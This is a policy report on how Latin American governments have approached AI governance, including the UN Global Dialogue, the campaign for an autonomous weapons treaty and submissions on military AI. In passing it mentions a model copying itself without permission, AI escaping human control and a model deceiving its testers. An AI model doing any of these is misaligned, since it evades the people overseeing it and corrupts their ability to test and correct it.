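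Both the panel and Guterres raised frontier risk in the opening session. Guterres asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods of evaluating and verifying risks. He also used the phrase "red lines" for human rights, saying that AI must never strip people of dignity and that humans must make the decisions in courts, hospitals and policing. Advocates of frontier safety usually apply the phrase to dangerous capabilities, such as a model copying itself without permission. His most detailed proposal was a pledge on children's safety with three rules for companies.

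The co-chairs later published a summary in their own names. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN office for digital technologies, lists the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

- AI's promise for development, provided that governments weigh it against the risks and build capacity as well as access
- the persistent divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions
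- human rights, and in particular the protection of children
- the need for international cooperation, with the UN as a "distinctive convening platform"

Frontier systems, loss of control and common testing methods are not among them, although Guterres and the panel had raised all three on the first morning. López and Tammsaar were looking for points on which many governments agreed, so they would have left out a subject that only a few delegations took up. The omission is good evidence that the governments in Geneva did not yet broadly agree on frontier risk, but it does not show that any of them rejected the panel's findings.

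The list is close to what Uruguay, Brazil and Costa Rica had asked for in June, and includes their requests on capacity, rights and the UN's role in some form. It has no separate item on developing countries' difficulty in testing models, which Ressa had raised directly with the ministers, though this could fall under "technical and institutional capacity". In a discussion at the Dialogue, Urvashi Aneja, who runs an Indian research studio, called the lack of oversight capacity "one of the least-discussed AI divides", according to eTrade for all.

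### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

On 10 November 2026, the day after Macron launched the Paris Call, Guterres urged governments in Paris to set up ways of governing AI before it escapes human control, according to ABC Color's *Guterres pide gobernanza para la IA* (2026). On 23 November he asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

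No Latin American government appears to have responded publicly by 5 December. Twelve days is a short time for a foreign ministry to take a position on a proposal that has no text, so the lack of a response does not mean that any government rejected it.

Earlier statements suggest how governments might answer Guterres's call. In June, Brazil's delegate asked for an "inclusive, fair, and legally sound international framework", and the G77 also wanted comprehensive international frameworks, so both would probably welcome a UN process. But Brazil wanted the framework to protect human dignity and democracy, and the G77 wanted it to include developing countries, while Guterres's argument in Paris was about losing control of the technology. Brazil and the G77 could support his call and still try to make unequal access the main subject. Paraguay, which voted against the panel in February, would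 have to decide whether it opposed only the panel or all UN governance of AI.

The second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will fall about halfway through Guterres's year.

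## The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

In November 2026 Brazil, Mexico, Panama and four other countries proposed that governments negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons within a year. No Latin American government is known to have asked for anything so demanding at the AI summits or in the talks on the Scientific Panel. Most of the region has been asking for binding law on these weapons since long before the 2023 Bletchley summit.

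### From the first calls to the Belén Communiqué

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva in 2014, and Cuba and Ecuador were already calling for a ban that year. In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile submitted a working paper asking for a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument, but the other parties did not agree to this. In March 2022 a group including Argentina, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Panama and Uruguay proposed a roadmap to a new protocol. By 2023 Argentina and several of the others had submitted a draft, called Protocol VI because the CCW already has five protocols.

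Supporters were also building toward a majority at the UN General Assembly. In October 2022, 70 states backed a joint statement there on autonomous weapons, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2023). The ICRC promotes the laws of war and has itself called for new rules.

Costa Rica then gave the region a text of its own. The country abolished its army after a civil war in 1948, and its ambassador had chaired the 2017 negotiations on the treaty banning nuclear weapons. On 23 and 24 February 2023, its government and FUNPADEM, a local foundation, held a conference in Belén, near San José. It was the region's first intergovernmental meeting on autonomous weapons, according to *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. "We cannot wait any longer," the vice-minister for multilateral affairs,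 Christian Guillermet-Fernández, told the closing session of an international meeting on autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch (2023)).

In the Belén Communiqué, the governments agreed to work together for "the urgent negotiation" of a legally binding instrument on autonomy in weapons, with both prohibitions and regulations. The instrument was meant to secure compliance with international law, respect ethical concerns and prevent the social and humanitarian harm that such weapons may cause, according to Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward*. The prohibitions and restrictions were meant to guarantee human control, according to The Tico Times' *Latin America Warns of the Urgent Need for Autonomous Weapons Legislation* (2023). Peru's foreign ministry was already using the phrase about prohibitions and regulations during the conference, according to Andina's *Peru participates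 in conference on social, humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons*, so officials had probably settled the main wording beforehand.

Twenty-nine states attended, including Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Colombia, and 33 joined the call. Latin America and the Caribbean have 33 independent states, so if the count of 33 joining is right, every government in the region joined, including Argentina and Nicaragua, which later abstained at the UN. Alberto Fernández was Argentina's president at the time, and Javier Milei took office ten months later.

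The communiqué is no more binding than a summit declaration. *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty*, by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, points out that the communiqué has no roadmap. The group still valued it for making political work outside the CCW seem normal and for bringing in Caribbean states that have no seat in the Geneva talks. The communiqué is stronger evidence of what governments wanted than a signature at Paris or New Delhi, because no outside host chose the subject or wrote the draft.

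Other regional texts followed within months. The ICRC's director for the Americas listed three in a speech to a conference of Caribbean states: a resolution of the General Assembly of the Organization of American States, a communiqué from the Central American Integration System and a resolution of the Central American Parliament. He urged the conference to agree on a declaration of its own, and the Caribbean Community adopted one that September. The membership of these bodies overlaps heavily, so the four texts do not represent four separate groups of supporters. Still, foreign ministries had several chances in 2023 to drop the demand for a treaty, and none of the four bodies did.

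### Prohibit some systems, regulate the rest

The phrase "prohibitions and regulations" refers to what diplomats call the two-tier approach, in which governments would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and set conditions on the use of all others.

International humanitarian law, the rules that apply in war, determines whether an attack is lawful. The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects, and the rule of proportionality prohibits them from causing civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. A commander can follow these rules only if she has a fair idea of what the weapon will hit, and where and when.

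Suppose an army releases a swarm of small drones over a town, with software trained to find and kill "fighters". The software looks for young men carrying long objects. It cannot reliably tell a rifle from a spade, and it does not recognise a man who is trying to surrender. The drones fly for hours after launch, and the officer who launched them does not know whom they will attack, so she cannot weigh the harm to civilians against the military gain. Choosing the time or place carefully would not fix this in an inhabited town, and the first part of the approach would ban the system.

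A warship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles is a different case. No human picks each target, because a missile may arrive seconds after it is detected. But the gun fires only at fast objects on a collision course, it covers a small area of sea, and the crew can turn it on when an attack is likely and off when a civilian aircraft approaches. Under the second part, the navy could keep the gun under conditions such as limits on target type, area and duration, and a trained operator able to intervene.

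Most of the argument would be over weapons between these two, such as a drone that circles over a battlefield for hours and dives on anything it classifies as a tank. Using it may be lawful in an empty desert but unlawful near a road with tractors and fuel lorries, so regulators would have to turn "limited area" and "limited time" into numbers or duties for commanders.

Supporters also disagree about how much to ban. In *Expert Panel on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*, a speech to the Costa Rican conference, Docherty (2023) proposed banning systems that apply force without meaningful human control and systems that target people. Banning the second type goes further than banning weapons that are already unlawful. A gun that guards a fenced minefield and fires at anyone who enters might satisfy the rule of distinction if only soldiers go there, but Docherty's treaty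 would ban it because it uses sensor data to choose people to kill. The communiqué's calls for prohibitions do not settle this question, which made it easier for 33 governments to agree.

At the same conference, Spoljaric Egger (2023), in *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference*, warned that unconstrained use of autonomous weapons "risks the loss of control over the use of ...". The words resemble the third mark of frontier-safety language, but she was discussing soldiers' loss of control over an attack when armies let sensors and software decide whom to attack, which could happen even with a crude system that has no general intelligence. A text about weapons also meets the second mark almost automatically, because weapons cause severe harm when they work as designed. The marks are therefore a poor guide to this debate, and a government's support for a weapons treaty is little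 evidence of its view of advanced models.

### Brazil's work in Geneva and the rule of consensus

Brazil has been both an advocate and a chair in the Geneva talks. After its 2018 proposal with Austria and Chile, a Brazilian ambassador, Flávio Damico, led the expert group, including at its March 2023 session. The report the group adopted that May included both parts of the two-tier idea in non-binding form. The group concluded that states must not use systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and that they should, where necessary, limit the targets, duration, area and scale of other systems' operations. Every party had to accept the report, including Russia and the United States, so Brazil's chairmanship was not solely responsible for this result.

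The expert group cannot start treaty negotiations by itself, because it works under a mandate from the parties to the convention and reports back to them. About every five years, the parties hold a review conference, which can give the group a new mandate or adopt a protocol. Because each step requires consensus, a government opposed to a treaty can object to the agenda, the wording of the report or mandate, or the final protocol. It can also stay in the talks for years, asking for one small change at a time.

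The convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to the Guardian, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Its parties banned lasers designed to blind soldiers in the mid-1990s. In 2003 they adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions after a war, but it does not ban any weapon.

One argument for consensus is that the parties include the states most likely to build autonomous weapons, and a rule that Russia, the United States, China and India all accept would constrain more armies than one that only their critics accept. Russia favours the forum, since its veto there gives it little reason to move elsewhere. In an automatic transcript published by UN Transcripts, a delegate calls the expert group "the optimal platform" for the subject. The delegate is almost certainly Russia's, because the speech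 goes on to accuse Ukraine of mining Russian territory.

The Netherlands has chaired the group since 2024. In that time the group has worked on a "rolling text", a draft of possible treaty elements that the chair revises after each session. In September 2025, 42 states declared that the text was good enough to begin negotiations and that they were ready to do so, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of more than 250 organisations that campaigns for a treaty.

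### The case against a treaty and the replies to it

India, Russia and the United States have resisted a treaty most consistently since the talks began, according to Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic.

Opponents of a treaty have long said that governments cannot regulate a weapon they have not defined, and autonomous weapons are difficult to define. The ICRC describes them as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention, a definition that, read literally, includes landmines. A definition limited to machines that learn or set their own goals would exclude nearly every weapon now in use. Autonomy is also easy to hide, because a drone that requires an operator to confirm each strike may need only a software update to remove that requirement.

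Supporters reply that treaty-makers usually settle definitions during negotiations and do not need one before they start. The two-tier approach also makes the exact definition matter less, since a weapon that falls under a broad definition may face conditions rather than a ban. The warship's gun could count as autonomous without any navy having to scrap it. The objection has weakened further since September 2026, when the expert group agreed on a definition with Russia and the United States present.

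A second argument against a treaty is that existing law suffices. Distinction and proportionality apply to every weapon, and a commander who releases an indiscriminate drone swarm already violates them. On this view a new treaty would add nothing, or might even suggest that the old rules did not cover the case. The Harvard clinic replies that those who wrote the existing law had human decisions in mind, not machines. The rules do not specify how much a commander must know about a system's behaviour before she launches it, or who is responsible for a death nobody foresaw. Governments have filled such gaps before. The CCW parties banned blinding lasers even though a general rule against unnecessary suffering already existed.

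Some supporters go beyond the legal question. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) reports that Egypt's delegate told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2023 that an algorithm must not be "in full control" of decisions to kill or harm people. That objection would apply even if the software improved.

The hardest objection to a treaty is that rivals may not follow it. If only one side in a war keeps a human in charge of each strike, the other may shoot faster and keep fighting when radio links fail. Inspectors would struggle to detect violations, because the forbidden feature may be a few lines of code. A government that expects to fight Russia has reason to worry about signing a treaty that Russia rejects, and Poland abstained on the General Assembly's 2025 resolution.

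Supporters usually answer that treaties influence even states that do not join them, by making a weapon disreputable and discouraging companies and banks from dealing in it. The two-tier approach would also let a country under attack keep many defensive systems. This is a partial answer at best, because disrepute works slowly and an army losing a war may not care about it.

Latin American governments can accept this weakness more easily than Poland can, because none of them expects to fight a great power soon. Supporting a treaty requires little military sacrifice from them, so their support is somewhat weaker evidence of conviction than the same support from a state at risk. But they do have a security interest. The Assembly's 2025 resolution mentions proliferation to "non-State actors", and criminal and rebel groups in Mexico and Colombia already attack with drones.

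### The votes in the General Assembly

In 2023, Austria and its partners brought the issue to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly votes on each disarmament text twice. The First Committee, which includes all member states, votes in October or November, and the plenary confirms the result some weeks later.

| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining | Latin American states against or abstaining |
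|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | None |
| Plenary, 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | None |
| First Committee, 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | None against |
| Plenary, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | None against |
| First Committee, 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | See the plenary vote |
| Plenary, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Argentina and Nicaragua abstained |
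| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | – | – | – |

Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution in December 2024, according to the United Nations, whose summary gives the number of abstentions but does not name the states that abstained. The 2026 figure of 163 states in favour comes from the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A plenary vote normally follows in December.

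Small changes in these vote totals mean little, because they depend on which delegations are present. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* reports that five states that had not voted yes in the committee in 2024, including Botswana and Grenada, did so in the plenary.

The texts also asked for much less than the Belén Communiqué did. In 2023 the Assembly requested a report from the Secretary-General on the legal, humanitarian, security and ethical questions, with contributions from governments, international organisations and the arms industry (*Large majority against killer robots* (2023)). The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York, which Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) described as a new forum. They were the first such talks open to all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against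 the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). In May 2025, 96 states attended. Later that year the Assembly called on the CCW parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". It encouraged further exchanges but did not arrange any. The campaign called this "extremely disappointing".

A vote in favour was therefore a vote for more work on the subject, which a government could support while doubting the need for a treaty. Sponsorship is better evidence of support for a treaty. Brazil, Costa Rica, Cuba, Guatemala, Mexico and Venezuela were among the first sponsors in October 2025, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), and four more Latin American states had joined them by the vote.

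| Position on the 2025 resolution | Latin American states |
|---|---|
| Sponsored it | Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Guatemala, Honduras, Mexico, Venezuela |
| Voted in favour or did not vote in the plenary | Bolivia, Chile, El Salvador, Panama, Paraguay, Peru, Uruguay |
| Abstained in the plenary | Argentina, Nicaragua |

Ten of the 31 sponsors were Latin American, although the region has only a tenth of UN members. Sponsorship is an imperfect measure of support, however. Chile, which had asked for a negotiating mandate in 2018, did not sponsor the text, and neither did Panama, which joined the most ambitious proposal in Geneva a year later. Venezuela sponsored it but had probably lost its vote over unpaid contributions. The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) does not include Venezuela in the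 roll calls on two other resolutions it sponsored that autumn, on outer space and nuclear disarmament.

Argentina's position changed more than that of any other government in the region. In 2022 its diplomats led the group that proposed a new protocol, and in February 2023 it joined the Belén call. That December, twelve days after Milei took office, it neither opposed the resolution nor abstained, but two years later it abstained. The United States also changed its position. It did not vote against the resolution in 2024, but in December 2025 it was one of six states that did, along with Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia.

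Argentina's other votes in that session suggest that it was siding with the United States and Israel. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, it was the only state to join them in voting against a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, and it also opposed a text on AI in the control of nuclear weapons. But it did not always vote with them. In the committee it voted for a resolution against an arms race in space, which only the United States and Israel opposed, and it abstained on autonomous weapons rather than voting against. Abstaining may have let the foreign ministry avoid opposing a cause it had recently led.

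Nicaragua's abstention, by contrast, seems to reflect its government's general alignment with Russia at the UN, though Russia voted against the autonomous weapons text and Nicaragua, like China and Iran, only abstained. On the same day, Nicaragua joined China, Iran, North Korea and Russia in voting against a Japanese-led resolution on nuclear disarmament, and a year earlier it had co-sponsored Russia's attempt to amend the Pact for the Future. Neither abstention has any obvious connection with a change of mind about the weapons themselves.

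### The expert group's text and the review conference of 2026

Secretary-General Guterres had asked governments to have a binding instrument by 2026, the year the expert group's mandate ended. On 5 September, the group agreed on a final text by consensus. The text defines lethal autonomous weapons systems, and Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) presented it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called it an important step in regulating these weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold, who works for an organisation that advocates new law, called the text heavily watered down and blamed the United States and Russia.

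The review conference, from 16 to 20 November, had to decide whether negotiations would begin. The September report gave it a starting point for negotiations. Before the conference, Travers (2026) wrote in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* that its discussions could lay the basis for a future instrument.

Brazil, Mexico and Panama brought the one-year proposal they had drafted with Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand. About a dozen states supported it, while a clear majority backed a slower version, a binding protocol by 2028. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and over the following days the supporters gave up one phrase after another. Løvold's account records the changes in wording.

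| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding parts, at first with a presumption that it would be a protocol |
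| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", and no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The Friday afternoon draft put the argument about existing law into treaty language. Governments would write down the rules they already had and develop new ones only "where appropriate". The 2:00 version no longer promised a binding result but kept the two-tier idea, the core of the Belén Communiqué. Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the verb, and both were gone by 3:30. Its head of delegation was said to have insisted that Moscow had not authorised him to agree to any negotiations.

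The conference ended just before 5:00 on 21 November with a plan to draw up a possible accord by 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", but also spoke of a glass "half full or half empty", according to ABC News. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Humanitarian groups gave much the same warning, according to *Killer robots* (Foulkes, 2026), a report for the American public broadcaster NPR.

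The three Latin American sponsors did not block the weak text, although the consensus rule gave them the same power to do so as Russia. Blocking it would have left no mandate at all. Supporters of a treaty usually lose more than its opponents when talks end without agreement, so the rule tends to favour opponents.

### Leaving the CCW

Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the CCW, as they did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions after talks inside it had produced too little. Every Latin American state except Cuba has joined the landmine treaty. Russia, the United States and China have joined neither treaty, and supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty would have to expect them to stay out of that one too.

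The General Assembly probably has enough votes to start negotiations on a treaty. By the Guardian's count, more than 100 states want new law, and the Belén Communiqué does not commit its signatories to any particular forum. Costa Rica has the most experience with such a process, from the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the Assembly initiated although the United States and Russia voted against it.

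Brazil's position is uncertain. It has never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and its diplomats complained at the time that the negotiations bypassed the CCW. Brazil also had cluster munitions manufacturers to protect, so procedure may not have been its only reason for staying out. It has spent years in the Geneva group on autonomous weapons, chairing it and sponsoring proposals. The November mandate runs until 2028, which gives a government that prefers Geneva a reason to wait.

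## Written submissions on military AI, and why frontier models got no treaty campaign

Governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons have also argued for it in written submissions, which don't need other governments' consent. The General Assembly has twice asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, on autonomous weapons in 2024 and on other military uses of AI in 2025. Most Latin American governments that replied in the first round asked for binding rules, but only Mexico and El Salvador clearly did so in the second. No Latin American government proposed a treaty on frontier models in either round.

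### The 2024 replies on autonomous weapons

The 2024 report summarised the views of 73 states, according to *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (Klare and Liang, 2024). The version that the UN General Assembly issued lists all nineteen Latin American states above a communiqué from an Ibero-American summit of March 2023, which repeats the Belén call for a binding instrument almost word for word. Thirteen of these states also sent their own reply or joined another. Argentina had changed presidents by the time the communiqué reached the UN in May 2024, so its listing mostly reflects the previous government's view.

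Nine of the nineteen also joined five other states in explaining their draft Protocol VI. It would ban any autonomous weapon that people cannot use with meaningful human control, including weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict, explain or trace. For other autonomous weapons, it would require that users be able to limit targets, duration, area and scale. The states also wanted rigorous testing, limits on the complexity of data processing, and regular reviews so that the rules keep up with the technology. The signatories called themselves a group of 16, but only 14 are named, and Argentina and Uruguay are missing.

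Argentina sent its own reply five months after Javier Milei took office. It described its role in the draft protocol and still wanted a distinction between banned and regulated weapons. But it wanted political declarations, codes of conduct and market rules alongside binding instruments, and it never asked for treaty negotiations to begin. The government's support for the treaty was therefore already weakening a year and a half before it abstained in the General Assembly. Uruguay's missing name is less significant, because it supported negotiations in Geneva the following year.

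Brazil has no separate reply in the report. Its position is clearer from the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), in which 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate. Brazil's delegate read it to the expert group on behalf of 39 parties to the convention, 12 of them Latin American, and three observers.

| State | Autonomous weapons, 2024 | Military AI in general, 2025 |
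|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Bans and regulation, with non-binding tools as well | Against "general or premature regulations" |
| Brazil | Treaty, in the Ibero-American text only | No reply in the report |
| Chile | Treaty, in the joint reply | Common understandings and confidence-building |
| Costa Rica | Treaty, in its own reply and the joint one | No reply in the report |
| Cuba | Treaty that also regulates semi-autonomous weapons, including drones | No reply in the report |
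| El Salvador | Treaty, in the joint reply | Responsible behaviour first, binding instruments as the ultimate goal |
| Guatemala | Treaty, in the joint reply; its own reply rests on the Geneva Conventions | No reply in the report |
| Honduras | Regulations, with no mention of a treaty | Describes its own equipment |
| Mexico | Treaty | Treaty on autonomous weapons |
| Peru | Treaty, in the joint reply | Dialogue and help for developing countries |

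These governments named harms well beyond the battlefield. Costa Rica feared that drug traffickers would use autonomous weapons to guard shipments, hold territory and attack the police. Honduras worried about hackers and armed groups taking over such systems, and thought that technological advances could pose "an alarming threat to the future of humankind". Guatemala was concerned about criminal law, because a weapon cannot stand trial and there might be nobody to convict for a killing that no human controlled.

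Honduras also mentioned that it had "basic autonomous weapons systems". But a year later its defence ministry described a remote-controlled vehicle for search and rescue and a prototype surveillance drone, and said that neither used AI or had any autonomous capability (Honduras 2025). The first reply was probably drafted carelessly, which suggests that small ministries may not check these texts closely.

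### The 2025 replies on military AI

The second round came from the Assembly's first resolution on AI in the military domain, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The Assembly adopted the resolution in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, 2024). The UN General Assembly listed 22 states as sponsors of the draft, including Brazil, Chile, the United States and Britain. Mexico was not among them, though it sponsored that autumn's resolution on autonomous weapons with Brazil, Costa Rica and Guatemala.

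This time the Secretary-General asked specifically about military uses of AI other than lethal autonomous weapons, so a government that didn't mention the treaty may just have been answering the question. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) includes replies from Argentina, Chile, El Salvador, Mexico and Peru, and UNODA posts late replies online.

Chile saw benefits in military AI, such as better logistics, cyber defence and planning for peacekeeping. It wanted countries to write national rules, exchange information and train officials. On autonomous weapons, it asked only for a "common understanding", a year after it had joined the call for treaty negotiations.

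The Chilean diplomats also wanted to stop "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful military AI, and to keep AI from helping states or terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. Helping them obtain such weapons is a severe harm in the sense of the second mark, and it is similar to the danger that Chile had acknowledged in the ministers' statement at Seoul. Few of Chile's own papers come as close to describing that danger. But South Korea's reply has almost the same sentences, probably because both governments were drawing on the text of a military AI summit in Seoul, which they had backed.

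Mexico went beyond the question, arguing that governments should not discuss military AI apart from autonomous weapons and asking again for a treaty by 2026. It also objected to the word "responsible", saying its use should not amount to tacit acceptance of autonomous military systems while clear law was lacking. Most governments in the field, including Chile, use the word routinely.

Argentina, by contrast, warned against rules that could restrict "legitimate defensive technologies", though it accepted meaningful human control as an "essential operational and normative condition". It also noted that it had dissociated itself from the Pact for the Future, which the Assembly had cited in the resolution's preamble.

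All these governments invoked much the same law: the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law. They disagree over whether a new treaty is also needed. On military AI as a whole, the General Assembly has so far agreed only to hold informal exchanges in 2026, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin's chapter *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

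### The summits on responsible military AI

Military AI has its own series of summits, called Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023, nine months before Bletchley, and 58 countries agreed on its "Call to Action". The second, hosted by South Korea in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action". Both texts are non-binding.

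Chile endorsed the outcomes of both military AI summits, and its 2025 reply listed them soon after its participation in the British, Korean and French summits on civil AI. Peru attended both military summits but reported endorsing only the second outcome. Mexico reported endorsing neither. The commitments it mentioned were the Belén Communiqué and a 2024 conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna.

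In June 2024, between the two summits, the foreign ministries of Chile and Costa Rica ran a regional workshop in Chile with Dutch and South Korean sponsorship. The Chilean foreign ministry's Spanish text lists eleven Latin American states as participants, but the UN's English translation omits Ecuador. Peru wrote that it also attended, although Chile did not list it.

The United States launched a separate political declaration on military AI in 2023, and Peru endorsed it. Panama's foreign ministry published the text in Spanish as *Declaración política sobre uso responsable de inteligencia artificial y autonomía* (2024), which suggests that Panama supports it, though less strongly than signing it would.

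These endorsements are voluntary, like those at the civil AI summits. Costa Rica could organise a workshop within this process and still campaign for a ban elsewhere, so the two approaches are compatible in practice, even if Mexico objects to the vocabulary.

### Law, tradition and an existing forum

Latin American governments drafted a protocol on autonomous weapons but have produced no draft on frontier models. One possible reason is that humanitarian law already covers weapons, which gives negotiators existing rules to start from. Mexico's list of systems to ban follows those rules almost item by item. It includes weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and weapons that cannot tell soldiers from civilians, weigh civilian losses or call off a mistaken attack. Anyone drafting limits on frontier models would have to work out such a list from scratch.

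However, the campaigning governments want a treaty because they find existing law inadequate. The 14 states behind the joint reply wrote that humanitarian law "does not hold all the answers", and Costa Rica agreed. Russia refuses new rules on the grounds that existing law is sufficient. Existing law also covers some uses of frontier models. New Zealand pointed out in 2025 that the conventions on biological and chemical weapons would apply to anyone who used AI to make such weapons. Existing law therefore explains why the weapons treaty was easier to draft, but much less about why governments wanted it.

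The region's disarmament tradition seems to explain these governments' motives better. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco barred nuclear weapons from Latin America, and governments from the region later worked for the bans on landmines and nuclear weapons. Costa Rica opened its 2024 reply by calling itself a "neutral country and unarmed democracy". Both the Belén and the Ibero-American texts cite a 2014 proclamation that declared the region a zone of peace.

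Chile's 2025 reply is evidence against this explanation. Chile raised the risk of AI helping terrorists to build weapons of mass destruction, which is a disarmament problem by any definition, but did not ask for a treaty. Argentina belongs to the same tradition, and a change of president was enough to weaken its support for the weapons campaign.

The third explanation is that autonomous weapons already had a UN forum. Argentina preferred the CCW because its members had discussed the subject for ten years and included the most technologically advanced states. The draft Protocol VI could be added to a convention that exists partly to develop the law of war. Frontier models had no comparable UN forum until the General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in 2025.

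Yet governments that wanted rules were willing to find or create forums for them. Mexico helped take autonomous weapons to the General Assembly partly because discussions were scattered across several forums, and Costa Rica convened its own conference. When the Latin American delegations got a UN forum on AI, they used it to ask for capacity building and fair access. The existing forum in Geneva mattered mostly because it gave the autonomous weapons campaign time. Eight years passed between the first Geneva talks in 2014 and the first draft of Protocol VI. Frontier models have been a subject of summit diplomacy for only three years, which may explain part of the contrast.

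### Visible victims and access to technology

A drone killing a farmer is easier to imagine than a model deceiving its testers. *Mas que robots asesinos* (2024), an article published in Chile, similarly argues that "killer robots" are more visible than other military uses of AI because they are lethal. The replies fit this pattern. Costa Rica described who would use such weapons and whom they would attack, while Chile wrote one general sentence about AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction.

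Visible victims cannot be enough to produce a treaty campaign, though. In New Delhi, Lula named women and children as victims of civilian AI, but he asked for UN-centred governance without proposing a treaty. The victims of frontier risks can also be easy to picture. The Seoul ministers gave the example of biological weapons, and every health ministry in the region saw what a new pathogen does during COVID-19.

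The last explanation is that limits on models might cause developing countries to lose access to them. Argentina and Chile both expressed this worry in writing. Argentina insisted in 2024 that no measure should "limit nor deny the right of States" to acquire and develop autonomous technologies, including AI. Chile wanted to control harmful military AI without undermining "equitable access" to civilian AI. South Korea wrote a similar sentence without this condition.

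Some of the evidence against this explanation comes from the same governments. Argentina helped to draft Protocol VI and Chile later joined it, so concern about access does not rule out support for a treaty. El Salvador thought that regulation would encourage innovation by giving researchers a clear and safe environment. But a ban on certain weapons would take away almost nothing that Latin American armies own, while limits on powerful models could affect the open models that universities and small firms in the region use. Concern about access is the best documented of the five motives, but no Latin American government is known to have given it as a reason for refusing limits on frontier models.

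### Austria's similar silence

The same contrast appears in Austria, which has led the campaign for an autonomous weapons treaty with Brazil and Mexico and has ample access to technology. In its 2025 reply, Austria described the danger from frontier models more concretely than any Latin American government did, warning that large language models could help malicious people modify pathogens. It proposed oversight and an exchange of good practice for that danger, and demanded a treaty only for autonomous weapons.

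Explanations that apply only to developing countries, or only to a region with a history of disarmament, are therefore incomplete. Explanations based on the forum, its long history and the ready-made legal test apply equally to Austria and Mexico.

Organised pressure is also consistent with both cases, but the five explanations omit it. Three groups of Latin American organisations sent the Secretary-General their views on autonomous weapons in 2024. One united Paraguayan organisations including TEDIC, another included ECPAT Guatemala and Perú por el Desarme, and the third included the University of Buenos Aires and a regional human security network. Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) counted 91 replies in total, 58 of them from states, groups of states or international organisations. No campaign of comparable size seems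 to have asked Latin American foreign ministries for a treaty on frontier models.

### The nearest counterexamples

El Salvador came closest to asking for binding rules on AI in general. In 2025 it wrote of an "urgent need to introduce adequate regulation in the field of AI", to protect users and society as well as people in war. It wanted governments to regulate or prohibit certain functions according to their risk, and named self-learning as a feature of the most worrying tools. Because the technology was moving faster than international law, it proposed starting with standards of responsible behaviour and building "comprehensive legal commitments" on them.

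This is only a partial counterexample. El Salvador was answering a question about military AI, and the functions it would prohibit included those that limit human control over the use of force. It did not mention general-purpose models. Its ambassador co-chaired the first Global Dialogue a year later, and the areas of convergence she and her Estonian colleague identified do not include binding rules.

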